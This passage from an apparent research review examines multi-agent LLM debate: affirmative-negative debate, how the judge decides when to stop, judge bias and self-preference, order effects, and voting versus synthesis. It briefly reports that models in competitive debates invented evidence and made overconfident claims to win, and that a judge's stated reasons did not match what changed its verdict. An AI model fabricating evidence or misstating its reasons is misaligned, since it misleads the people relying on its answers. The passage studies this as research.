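GPT-3.5-Turbo got 26.0% of Liang and colleagues' trick arithmetic questions right by itself. With p = 0.26, the condition is 0.74q > 0.26h, so debate helps even if it overturns right answers at almost three times the rate at which it corrects wrong ones. With p = 0.90, the condition is 0.10q > 0.90h, so debate helps only if it corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it overturns right ones.

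Debate raised the model's score on those questions to 37.0%. If it never overturned a right answer, it needed to correct only about 15% of the wrong ones to reach that score. On questions where the model is already 90% accurate, corrections by an opponent with the same q of 0.15 would add 1.5 points, and overturning just one in sixty right answers would cancel that gain.

Liang and colleagues chose both of their main tests because the intuitive answer is usually wrong, so they tested the method where an automatic opponent can help most and do the least harm. As models improve, p rises, and the same opponent gives less net benefit unless h also falls.

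The burden of keeping h low rests mainly on the judge. When two independent reviewers disagree, the disagreement is itself a warning that someone has made a mistake. An opponent with orders to disagree gives no such warning, because it would have objected anyway. The judge has to work out from the arguments alone whether this objection is one of the good ones. (The number of possible answers matters too. If there are only two, an opponent that rejects a wrong answer must end up with the right one, but if there are many it can easily propose a different mistake.)

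Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, found evidence of this cost. They ran Liang and colleagues' method, under the name Multi-Persona, with GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions. Averaged over all seven, its final answers were *less* accurate than the affirmative side's opening answers, whereas peer debate improved substantially on its opening answers. Smit and colleagues blame the negative side, which they call the "devil", for objecting even when the opening answer was right. (In Liang and colleagues' picture of the circle debate, the devil is the affirmative side.)

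They then made the devil's level of agreement adjustable by adding "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" to its prompt. No model follows the percentage exactly, but a higher X produced more agreement in the first round. On 376 questions from the US medical licensing exam, raising X improved Multi-Persona's accuracy by about 15%. The researchers then used X = 90 on MedQA, the full set of 1,273 exam questions, and Multi-Persona went from the worst method they had tested to the best.

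More agreement improved accuracy on MedQA and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, but on the trick arithmetic questions an opponent that disagreed strongly did better. The condition above suggests that this is because GPT-3.5 was right less often on the arithmetic. Its best accuracy with a single call was 50% there, compared with 60% on MedQA and 75% on PubMedQA. To break even, q therefore had to equal h on the arithmetic, but had to be one and a half times h on MedQA and three times h on PubMedQA. Smit and colleagues had also turned each arithmetic problem into a choice between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, so a devil that rejected the wrong answer had only the right one left.

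A low starting accuracy isn't enough for an opponent to help. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a single call got at most 33% right and Multi-Persona at most 29%. An opponent can't correct much if neither copy can answer the question, because q is then close to zero.

The medical result should be discounted somewhat because the researchers explored the setting on 376 MedQA questions, so they partly tuned the method on the benchmark used to test it. The setting also carried over well to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. An opponent that agrees 90% of the time is closer to a reviewer that is free to object, and the improvement suggests that on ordinary questions, allowing an agent to object helps more than requiring it to disagree.

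### Assigned and sincere disagreement

Without assigned sides, the copies argue only when they really differ, and such differences don't last. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a study of panels of debating models, found that one round of debate removed almost all disagreement, and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. An extra check that corrected mistakes before the debate had no effect afterwards. Agents without assigned sides can also hold on to wrong answers. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents in the minority kept a correct answer more readily than they gave up a wrong one. An assigned opponent at least guarantees that somebody states the case against the first answer.

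Assigning opposing roles can make results worse. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of different models look for errors in GPT-4's responses. They scored the results with F2, a measure out of 100 that gives more weight to finding real errors than to avoiding false alarms. Liang and colleagues' scheme scored between 32.1 and 68.8 across six pairings, while the better debater in each pair, working alone, scored about 82. A more openly competitive debate, in which each side tried to persuade the judge of an assigned answer, scored between 24.9 and 80.2. Its transcripts contained invented evidence and overconfident claims.

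Chen and colleagues also tried the competitive debate only on responses where the two models had disagreed from the start, which comes closest to directly testing assigned against sincere dissent. Scores rose, so some of the damage had come from making the models argue when they already agreed. But the scores were still lower than those of a collaborative version, in which debaters supplied missing evidence and conceded each other's correct points, and which scored between 79.2 and 86.3. The instruction to win therefore did harm even when the disagreement was sincere.

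Liang and colleagues could hardly use a rule that skips the debate when the two copies of the model agree. At temperature zero, copies given the same prompt would almost always agree, so the rule would skip nearly every debate. The method needs either an assigned opponent or some other source of variety.

An assigned opponent may also argue less convincingly. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research on human teams in which people playing devil's advocate struggled to argue for things they didn't believe, and produced weaker or more superficial objections. Carro and colleagues looked for the same effect in models. They recorded each model's usual answer to every question and kept only the questions that the models answered consistently when the wording changed. All four models were more persuasive when they defended their usual answer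 than when they argued against it.

Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told which side the model usually took, it rated those *against* the model's usual answer as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. So lack of effort probably doesn't explain why they lost. A likelier reason is that the judge already favored one side. It picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, no matter which models were debating. Models tend to favor the same answers, so a debater that argues against its own usual answer is often arguing against the judge's as well.

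This is awkward for a debate between copies of a model, where the opening answer is more or less the model's usual answer and the negative side almost always argues against it. If Carro and colleagues' finding carries over to factual questions, the opponent is at a disadvantage whether the opening answer is right or wrong. That disadvantage lowers h, which is good, but also lowers q.

It is also unclear how much an instruction to oppose changes the debaters' own answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three recent models discuss 50 political and social questions, and set a friendly, neutral or hostile tone for each turn. Models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies after friendly instructions, depending on the group, and in 9.5% to 19.3% after hostile ones. Yet in over 90% of comparisons, a model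 chose the same option at the end of the debate as at the start.

These were matters of opinion, on which a model has no particular reason to change its position. A demonstrable arithmetic error might be easier to concede. In affirmative–negative debate, neither debater has to change its position, because the judge can adopt a better answer from the negative side while the affirmative side keeps defending the old one. In peer debate, a group that decides by vote can change its answer only if some members change theirs.

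### Giving debaters different methods

Some researchers keep the variety and drop the opposition, by assigning each agent a way of working instead of a side to defend. (An intermediate form appears in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), where several evaluators start from different verdicts on whether a summary is faithful to its source, and then debate towards a shared one.)

*Unleashing Diverse Thinking Modes in LLMs through Multi-Agent Collaboration* (He and Feng, 2025) describes a system with two modes. In both, one agent answers and another evaluates the answer. For questions about everyday knowledge, a third agent then supplies relevant facts, a fourth proposes a line of reasoning, and the first agent revises its answer using both. For mathematics, the evaluator looks for the faulty step, a "refiner" rewrites only that step, and a judge checks the whole solution. The critics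 have specific things to look for and can conclude that nothing is wrong.

With Llama-3-8B, a small open model, the system beat a single direct answer on all four sets of everyday questions, for example by 84.1% to 79.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With the larger Qwen-2.5-32B, it did better on two sets and worse on two. As the accounting above would suggest, the larger model benefited less because it was already right about nine times in ten, which left more correct answers that revision could make wrong.

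In *Unfixing the Mental Set* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model called the "strategy generator" G reads the problem x and proposes one strategy for each agent, G(x) → S₁, …, S_M. Each agent Aᵢ first solves the problem with its own strategy, yᵢ = Aᵢ(x; Sᵢ), then reads the others' solutions and revises its own. In tests on mathematics and science questions, with three agents and two rounds, these tailored strategies did better than giving every agent ordinary chain-of-thought prompting or using a fixed list of standard strategies.

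Unlike an assigned objection, a disagreement between two such agents is informative, because neither was told to disagree. If they reach the same answer by different methods, that is some evidence that the answer is right. The weak point is the generator's training, which uses no answer key. Wu and colleagues train it on strategies whose solutions matched the group's majority answer, after removing solutions that were too similar to each other. When most of the agents make the same mistake, the generator therefore learns from the strategies that led to it.

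## How the judge works: discriminative and extractive modes

Whether an opponent that always disagrees does more good than harm depends mainly on the judge, which also decides how long the debate lasts.

### The procedure

Liang and colleagues set the limit at three rounds. With x for the question and H for the debate history, their procedure goes:

1. The program starts the history with the question alone, H = [x].
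2. The affirmative side speaks, then the negative side, and the program adds each speech to H.
3. The judge reads H in *discriminative mode* and returns J_d(H), which is True if it finds that the debate has produced a correct solution and False otherwise.
4. If J_d(H) = True, the debate ends with that solution.
5. If J_d(H) = False and fewer than three rounds have passed, the program goes back to step 2.
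6. If the third round also ends in False, the judge reads the whole history in *extractive mode* and returns a final answer, J_e(H) = a.

Ending a debate at step 4 is called the *adaptive break*. A debate that stops after one round takes three model calls, while one that runs to the limit takes nine plus the extraction.

Formally, the discriminative mode tests whether the debate can stop and outputs true or false, while the extractive mode is a fallback for debates that never pass that test. The two can look like alternative ways of picking a winner because the judge is prompted after every round to "evaluate both sides' answers and decide which one is correct." In practice, then, one reply contains both the decision to stop and the winning answer. *Multi-Agent Debate*, a tutorial for the AgentScope toolkit, which reimplements the method, follows the formal definition and has the moderator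 decide whether the debate can yield the correct answer in the current round.

The pseudocode in Liang and colleagues' first version muddies this further. There, J_e runs after the loop however the loop ended, so extraction would follow even a successful break, whereas the text of the same paper reserves it for debates without a decision. (Read literally, the loop also runs one round more than its limit.)

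In the code published under the name of The MAD Team (2023), the judge replies in JSON, a format with labelled fields that software can read. The field "debate_answer" holds the answer and "Reason" holds the justification. The program treats an empty answer field as no decision. One public copy, adapted to run Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, also contains the fallback. A fresh instance with the same opening instructions as the judge gets one prompt to list the candidate answers and another to choose among them.

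In that copy, the fresh instance reads only the two *opening* speeches, although J_e(H) is supposed to use the whole history. In the puzzle about Alice's average speed, the negative side gave the right answer only in its second speech, so a final judge limited to the openings would have found only one candidate answer, which was wrong. The copy also leaves out the adaptive break, so it is imperfect evidence about the program that produced the published results.

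### The "eat up" debate, round by round

The translation debate from the first section shows the discriminative mode giving both of its possible outputs.

In round one, after the opening speeches for "eat up" and "eliminate", the judge rated both translations valid, said the choice might depend on context and tone, and reported no clear preference. So J_d(H) = False, and the debate continued. This was overcautious, because the sentence itself supplies the context by referring to an enemy division.

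In round two, the affirmative side conceded that "eliminate" conveys complete destruction but kept defending the literal verb, and the negative side largely repeated its point about military usage. This time the judge chose "Eliminate an enemy division", so J_d(H) = True and the debate ended without a third round or extraction.

The only new element in round two was the affirmative side's concession, but the judge didn't mention it. Instead, it credited the negative side with an argument that side hadn't made, that "eliminate" better captures the intensity and seriousness of the military language. The judge's stated reasons therefore don't reliably show what changed its verdict.

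A judge that is formally only deciding whether to stop may end up writing the answer, as happened in a second translation debate in the first version of the paper. The Chinese sentence is about someone who got famous liquor "from the back door", an idiom for unofficial channels. In its opening speech, the negative side offered a translation that kept "from the back door", then called that phrase inaccurate and suggested "from an unofficial source". The judge again found no clear preference. In round two, the debaters agreed with each other. The judge then took "liquor" from one candidate and "from an unofficial source" from another, and combined them into a translation that neither side had proposed in full.

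### What can go wrong

The judge has no answer key. J_d(H) = True means that the judge *believes* the debate has produced a correct solution, which leaves room for three errors:

- *Stopping on a wrong answer.* The judge returns True and adopts a mistake. No later step can repair this, because the debate is over.
- *Continuing past a right answer.* The judge returns False although one side already has the solution. This costs at least one more round, and the right answer may get lost in it. The first round of the "eat up" debate is a harmless example.
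- *Extracting the wrong answer.* The debate reaches its limit, and the judge picks or assembles a wrong answer although the transcript contains a right one.

The judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it gets several chances to stop the debate. Suppose both sides are wrong after every round, and the judge has a 10% chance each time of accepting one of their answers. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance over three rounds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Errors by one model on one question are probably not independent, so the true figure may well be lower.

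A judge that never returned False would also do badly, as another puzzle from the first version shows. The debaters have to find the new weight of a ton of apples that dries from 90% water to 80% water. The affirmative side assumed that the weight of the water stays constant and got 1.125 tons, which is more than the apples weighed before drying. The negative side objected that the weight of the solids stays constant instead, but gave no figure. If the debate had stopped there, the judge's only available answer would have been wrong. The negative side later worked out that the 0.1 tons of solids must make up a fifth of the new total, which gives 0.5 tons.

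### Does the judge know when to stop?

To test the adaptive break, Liang and colleagues made the judge extract an answer after a fixed number of rounds instead of letting it decide when to stop. Extracting after round one gave the highest score of any fixed round on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, but the adaptive break scored higher. They conclude that most debates produce a good translation in the first round and that forcing them to continue does harm. When the judge was free to stop, most debates ended after one round. Longer debates tended to involve sentences whose translations people rated lower, which suggests that the judge continued mainly on harder sentences.

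In this comparison, however, the forced debates ended with J_e, while most of the others ended with J_d, so some of the adaptive break's lead may come from how the judge chose an answer, not only from when it chose. Liang and colleagues also warn that automatic measures are bad at detecting a change of one or two words, which is often all that separates a right translation from a wrong one in this test. Human ratings of both modes at the same round would have been stronger evidence.

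Another possible explanation for the high number of one-round debates is that models take sides too readily when asked to judge. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) presented models with scenarios on which people have no consensus. The models were fairly neutral when asked directly, but much more likely to take a stance when acting as judges. If that tendency carries over to questions with right answers, a judge will return True before it has good grounds to.

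*Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) found a similar problem when models could interrupt a speaker. Models guided only by a prompt were overconfident and interrupted too early. In a guessing game, interruptions reduced the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 74.3% to 50.0%. The researchers also ran debates on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, with one side arguing for the right answer, the other for a wrong one, and a moderator free to interrupt once it was confident. Interruptions hardly changed accuracy, but they increased the average debate length from 1,531 tokens to 1,690.

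To train the model, the researchers simulated how conversations would continue from many interruption points, and labelled a point as good if interrupting there saved tokens without reducing performance. After fine-tuning on these labels, the same small model needed only 782 tokens per debate, and was at least as accurate. But simply telling the speakers to be concise brought the figure down to 829. Judging a half-finished speech is harder than judging a completed round, so these results probably overstate the problem for Liang and colleagues' judge.

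An alternative is to let a statistical rule decide. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, had several judges debate a verdict among themselves. After each round t, their program estimates how the rate of correct verdicts, ψ, is distributed across the judges. It then compares the cumulative distribution F_t with that of the previous round:

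D_t = max over ψ of |F_t(ψ) − F_{t−1}(ψ)|.

The debate stops once D_t stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. This avoids asking a model how confident it is, but the estimate relies on counts of *correct* verdicts, so it requires an answer key. With one, the rule can find a sensible number of rounds for a batch of questions. It can't be used to determine whether a particular debate has reached the truth, because judges can also settle firmly on a wrong verdict.

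### Exchanging strong and weak models

Liang and colleagues also tested how much the quality of the judge matters. They combined GPT-3.5-Turbo with Vicuna-13B, a smaller and weaker open model, and measured the resulting translations:

| Debaters | Judge | COMET | Human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-13B | 79.9 | 3.20 |
| Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 80.4 | 3.25 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Vicuna-13B | 83.2 | 3.47 |
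| GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 84.4 | 3.69 |

They conclude that strong debaters with a weak judge do better than weak debaters with a strong judge, and that the choice of judge "plays a secondary role". The table supports the first claim. Better debaters raised the human rating by 0.27 or 0.44, depending on the judge, whereas a better judge raised it by 0.05 or 0.22.

But GPT-3.5-Turbo is a better translator than Vicuna even without a debate, so most of the difference between the top and bottom halves of the table is not due to debate. To isolate the judge's contribution, we can compare the debates with GPT-3.5-Turbo's unaided first translations, which got an average human rating of 3.42 over all 1,000 test sentences. Debate raised this by 0.27, to 3.69, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, but by only 0.05 with Vicuna as the judge. The weaker judge therefore removed about four-fifths of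 the benefit of debate. With that judge, debate scored slightly below self-reflection (3.51) in the human ratings and just below the unaided translations (83.6) on COMET.

So the judge seems to matter a great deal for whether debate is worth running at all. It also mattered more with strong debaters than with weak ones, presumably because Vicuna's debates gave the judge fewer good translations to find. (Weak judges can still be useful in oversight, though *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that those which summarise the arguments instead of verifying them gain nothing.)

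### Whom the judge chooses

Liang and colleagues counted how often the judge adopted each side's answer over 200 debates. The final version of the paper gives four combinations of models, and the first version has one more, the third row here:

| Affirmative | Negative | Judge | Affirmative chosen | Negative chosen | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 87 | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 67 | 124 | 9 |
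| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 78 | 114 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 52 | 136 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 120 | 77 | 3 |

They conclude from the first two rows that the judge consistently favours the negative side. They believe this contributes to the method's success, since the affirmative side tends to make mistakes on hard questions. The preference is clear for GPT-4, but the evidence for GPT-3.5 is weak. A judge that tossed a coin in each of the 191 decided debates would produce a split at least as uneven as 104 to 87 more than one time in five.

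It is also uncertain how much the preference helped. In the first version's human evaluation, GPT-3.5 resolved the ambiguity correctly in 62.5% of the 200 sentences alone and in 79.5% after debate, a net gain of 34 sentences. Yet the judge chose the negative side 104 times. Many of those verdicts must have replaced one acceptable translation with another, replaced one mistake with another, or introduced an error that offset a correction elsewhere. For GPT-4, the paper reports translation quality only for the model working alone, so it is impossible to tell whether its stronger preference for the negative side came from better objections or from a stronger bias. GPT-4 alone resolved 68.5% of the ambiguities correctly, more than GPT-3.5, so its opening answers should have needed correction less often.

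The other claim is that a judge prefers the debater that runs on its own model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the GPT-4 debater beat GPT-3.5 by 136 verdicts to 52 when it argued the negative side and by 120 to 77 when it argued the affirmative. The combined total is 256 to 129, too large a difference to be chance.

But GPT-4 was also the stronger debater. Its unaided translations of these sentences got a human rating of 3.41, compared with 3.14 for GPT-3.5. A fair judge would also have chosen its side more often, so we can't use the two rows in the final version to distinguish favouritism from good judgement.

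The row that the final version omits is more informative, and it mostly counts against the claim. When GPT-3.5 judged debates between itself and GPT-4, it chose GPT-4's side 114 times and its own 78 times. If it had mainly favoured its own model, it should have chosen its own side more often. With the same debaters in the same roles, the GPT-4 judge chose GPT-4's side 136 times. The difference between the judges could come from a mild bias in either one, or from GPT-4 being better at recognising the better translation. Blind human ratings of the competing translations would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

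### Later evidence on self-preference

Self-preference is usually measured by how much higher a judge scores its own answers than other models' answers, but *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that this gap also grows when the judge's own answers are better. The paper instead compares the judge's score for its own answer with a "gold" judgment that stands in for the answer's real quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a different control for cases where the judge prefers its own *inferior* answer. It checks how often the judge makes the same mistake in favour of an equally poor answer from a similarly capable model. A judge will sometimes pick a bad answer because the question is hard, so only the excess over this rate counts as self-preference.

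*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a November 2026 study of medical questions, found that self-preference remained after controls of this sort. It compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give the same answer, so the quality of the answer can't explain the difference. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, so a simple count of wins would have made Qwen look unbiased, but it still ranked its own answers higher than the rest of the panel did. The judges didn't know who had written each answer, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

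Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, got nearly the opposite result. They had models judge selections instead of written text, which removed differences in style, and used a task without right answers. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and after controlling for quality and each judge's harshness, a small preference for others' selections remained. But judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them.

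These findings are compatible if self-preference depends mainly on the content or style of the text. A model that favours a certain treatment will recommend it when answering and reward it when judging, even if it doesn't recognise its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* similarly describes the effect as an affinity for the model's own output. A selection from a list has no writing style, and a task with no right answer leaves no error for the judge to share with the model that answered.

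In a debate between copies of one model, all the text comes from the judge's own model, so authorship gives neither side an advantage. But if the judge prefers familiar content, that would add to the disadvantage, described in the previous section, that an opponent faces when it argues against the judge's usual answer. Hiding names would not help, because the judge in Liang and colleagues' procedure already sees only "affirmative" and "negative". A judge from a different developer might help, though perhaps not fully, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that merely function similarly to them.

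### Order effects

A preference for the last speaker would instead favour the negative side. Carro and colleagues found such a preference in most of their turn-based debates. Their prompt asked the judge to decide who presented "the more convincing case" as well as which stance was right, and this may have encouraged it to reward rhetoric. Liang and colleagues' prompt asks only for the correct answer, but in both setups the judge has just read the last speaker's reply and seen no rebuttal to it.

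The prompt's labels and layout can also affect the verdict. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found a bias towards the side in second position, and tested whether verdicts depend on naming the sides A and B, 1 and −1, or Pro and Con. Liang and colleagues used "affirmative" and "negative", which are not neutral words, and didn't test other names.

When a judge compares two independent answers, researchers usually check for order effects by showing the answers in both orders and seeing if the verdict changes. The speeches in a debate can't be reordered this way, because the second replies to the first. Researchers instead have to rerun the debate with the models' roles swapped, as Liang and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Over those 400 debates, each model argued each side equally often, and the GPT-4 judge chose the negative side 213 times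 and the affirmative side 172 times. The negative side therefore had a modest advantage that the models' relative strength can't explain. But that side both spoke last and had to find fault with the opening answer, and the comparison can't show which of these caused the advantage.

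## Choosing, synthesising or voting: ways to settle a debate

Every debate procedure needs a rule for turning the speeches into one answer. In Liang and colleagues' method the judge adopts one side's answer or extracts one from the transcript, but many other systems leave the decision to the debaters. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, found that 20.6% of the systems it covers require consensus, 13.4% have a judge evaluate the arguments and 5.2% use weighted votes. The main rules are:

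- *Choosing*: a judge reads the candidate answers and returns one of them unchanged.
- *Synthesising*: a judge reads the candidates and writes a new answer, which may match none of them.
- *Scoring*: a judge marks the arguments, and the answer with the best marks wins.
- *Voting*: the debaters vote, or a program counts their final answers.
- *Consensus*: the debaters carry on until enough of them agree.

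Most experiments that compare choosing with synthesising use drafts that models wrote without access to each other's work, so they test only the last step of a debate. The experiments on voting, consensus and scoring described below use real debates.

### What a judge that only chooses cannot do

Some simple accounting separates choosing from synthesising. Let c be the chance that at least one candidate is right, k the chance that the judge keeps a right answer when there is one, and b the chance that the judge builds a right answer when there is none. Then

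accuracy = ck + (1 − c)b.

A judge that only chooses among the debaters' answers can't be right when all of them are wrong (b = 0), so its accuracy can't exceed c, the share of questions on which at least one debater is right. Voting among existing answers has the same limit. A judge that synthesises a new answer doesn't have this limit, but it can also spoil a right answer, so k, the share of questions it gets right when at least one debater is right, may fall.

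Suppose the candidates include a right answer on 80 of 100 questions (all numbers here are invented). A judge that chooses a candidate, and keeps the right answer 90% of the time, gets 72 questions right. A judge that synthesises, keeps right answers equally often and builds one on 15% of the other 20 questions gets 75. But if rewriting lowers the rate of keeping right answers to 85%, the synthesising judge gets 71 (68 + 3), one fewer than the judge that chooses. In this example, a one-point change in the rate of keeping right answers affects the total as much as a four-point change in the rate of building them.

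Synthesising therefore has the most room to help on questions where the candidates are usually all wrong, but a judge running on the same model is also least likely to do better on those questions. On a yes-or-no question with a debater on each side, one of them must be right, so c is 1 and a synthesising judge has nothing to add.

### Measured values from a puzzle solver

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports enough to work out all three quantities. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Land's system collected up to 29 independent attempts from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, some working from text, some from images and some by writing code. Three instances of GPT-5.2 then read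 all the attempts in full, and each named two answers, which could be new. A points system reduced these to two final guesses, the number the benchmark allows.

On 167 public test grids, at least one attempt was right in 144 cases (c = 86.2%). The system kept a right answer in 127 of those (k = 88.2%) and built one in 1 of the other 23 (b = 4.3%), for a total of 128 grids, or 76.6%. Letting the judges choose gained seven grids over submitting the two most common answers. Letting them synthesise new answers, which they did 17 times, gained one more.

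In all seven cases the right answer was in the minority. On one puzzle, twelve attempts gave one wrong grid, eight gave another, and only one was right. The judges noticed that the attempts shared a rule and differed only over what happens at the edge of the grid. They used the two guesses to cover both readings, which isn't possible in a debate that has to end in one answer.

The judges also lost 17 correct answers, in some cases because they sided with the majority. In one puzzle, water flows downwards in all the examples, but the test grid adds walls that block it. Most attempts ignored the walls, and the judges discarded the few that handled them correctly.

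Land tuned the system on these public puzzles, so its scores here may be slightly high. It scored 72.9% on puzzles it had not seen, compared with 76.1% on these by the benchmark's own scoring. GPT-5.2 judged the attempts but also produced 21 of the 29, so the gain over voting can't be explained by the judge being stronger than the candidates.

Agreement was still good evidence on easy puzzles. The system stopped after eight attempts if they agreed strongly. It did so on 37 grids and got 36 of them right.

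### Writing a new answer or picking one

Smaller models seem to be worse at choosing. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared choosing with synthesising, allowing four model calls for each. In both, a model wrote three independent answers, then used the fourth call either to pick the best one or to write a new answer with the three as reference. Voting by self-consistency used all four calls to generate answers.

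With GPT-4o mini, synthesising scored 78.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while voting scored 77.3% and choosing 76.8%. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, synthesising scored 42.2%, voting 40.4% and choosing 38.4%. A single answer without sampling scored 41.1% on GPQA, higher than both voting and choosing. The other three models, all small, showed a similar pattern, although voting and synthesising scored about the same on school mathematics.

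Li and colleagues suggest that ordinary training teaches a model to write answers but gives it little practice in judging them. Their breakdown for Llama 3 8B fits this explanation. Synthesising had its clearest advantage when one of the three candidates was right, so it raised k. It also succeeded on some questions where all three were wrong, which they take as a sign that the model can build a correct solution from incorrect ones.

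There is a simpler explanation for those successes. A model that reads four bad solutions and then answers correctly may have ignored them and solved the problem itself. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, tested this by giving the model another attempt without the candidates. The model was Qwen3-4B, a small open one, and the questions were 60 hard problems from two school competitions, AIME and HMMT. Farmanfarmaian grouped the sets of four candidates by how many were right. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

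| Right candidates out of four | Synthesised from the candidates | Solved afresh | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0 |
| One | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

In the top row, synthesis has a b of 15.5%, below the comparison figure of 27.7%, so reading the wrong solutions made the model less likely to find the right one. On the AIME problems, 84.5% of its wrong answers repeated one it had just read, whereas only 37.1% of the wrong answers from fresh attempts happened to match one.

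Copying may not fully explain the drop in accuracy, because solutions to unrelated problems also lowered it, by 16.4 points. The model also wrote much less when it had candidates to read, averaging 1,737 tokens on the all-wrong sets compared with 8,310 for a fresh attempt, so it may have done less of its own reasoning.

Models can combine partial results when a task requires it. In one constructed task, the answer was the sum of two numbers, each found in a different wrong candidate. The model succeeded 76.7% of the time when given the candidates and never without them. Competition problems can rarely be divided into such clearly separate parts.

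The result for all-wrong sets comes from one small model and about 20 problems where the two methods differed. In the bottom row, voting's lead over synthesis could be chance. The middle row is the best case for having a judge read the candidates, because a lone right answer usually loses a vote, but even there the lead over a fresh attempt was statistically uncertain.

Other evidence suggests that judges seldom build a right answer from wrong ones. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) found that synthesis did so on about 1% of questions, and Land's one success in 167 is 0.6%. These figures correspond to the whole second term, (1 − c)b. So when synthesising beats choosing on questions with one right answer, the most likely reason is a higher k.

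Users of such a system can see how many candidates agree, but not how many are right. For short answers, a sensible policy would be to accept an answer that most candidates share and otherwise have a judge read the reasoning. Land's system does roughly this.

### Combining long answers

Voting doesn't work for research reports or essays, because no two will match. Each point has to be assessed separately, since a long answer can get some right and miss others.

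Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, measured which points survive. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 independently answered 100 research questions without looking anything up. Another model, Grok 4.6, organised the three answers into notes on their claims, conflicts and sources, and a separate call to Grok wrote the final answer from the notes alone. For comparison, Grok also wrote an answer directly from the three candidates in one call. A further model marked every answer against a detailed list of criteria. The table gives the share of desirable points that each final answer covered:

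| Candidates that made the point | Points | Written from notes | Written directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 933 | 2.3% | 2.4% |

Synthesis kept about half of the points that appeared in only one of the three answers, whereas choosing a whole answer at random would keep a third of them on average. The bottom row, the equivalent of b, is again close to zero.

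On a question about New Zealand's structural-steel market, one candidate answer had a table of employment figures and another proposed ways to estimate missing production data. The final answer used both, with a warning that the employment figures were estimates, and scored 88.1 out of 100, compared with 81.7 for the best candidate. On a question about insurance for journalists in the Balkans, the notes excluded a ranking of insurers because the candidates had not compared the policies' wording. The final answer lost marks for omitting the ranking, though the caution seems reasonable.

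Over all 100 questions, the answers written from notes averaged 71.0, close to Claude's 70.5. Picking the best candidate for each question after seeing the marks would have given a slightly higher average, 72.4. Grok, which wrote the answers from notes, averaged only 50.2 alone, so their score can't be explained by the writer being stronger than the candidates.

The advantage of notes over direct writing is doubtful. The notes method scored 1.9 points higher overall, but it produced about three times as many tokens in the combining step. On the 68 questions where the provider reported the same version of Grok for both methods, direct writing scored 1.7 points higher. There is stronger evidence that both methods kept widely shared points better than unique ones.

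### Voting and consensus in real debates

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, held debates between three copies of a Llama 3 model, each with a different expert persona, and tested seven rules for settling them. Under the three consensus rules, each agent said whether it agreed with the previous message, and the debate ended when more than half, more than 66% or all of the agents agreed. Under the four voting rules, the agents debated for three rounds, wrote final answers and then voted. Depending on the rule, each agent cast one vote, ranked the answers, divided 25 points among them or approved as many as it liked. A tie led to another round.

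Approval voting mostly failed. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, 59% of debates ended without a decision because the agents approved nearly everything. The other rules gave these average scores:

| Question set | Voting, 8B model | Consensus, 8B model | Voting, 70B model | Consensus, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
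| GPQA (graduate science) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step, yes or no) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
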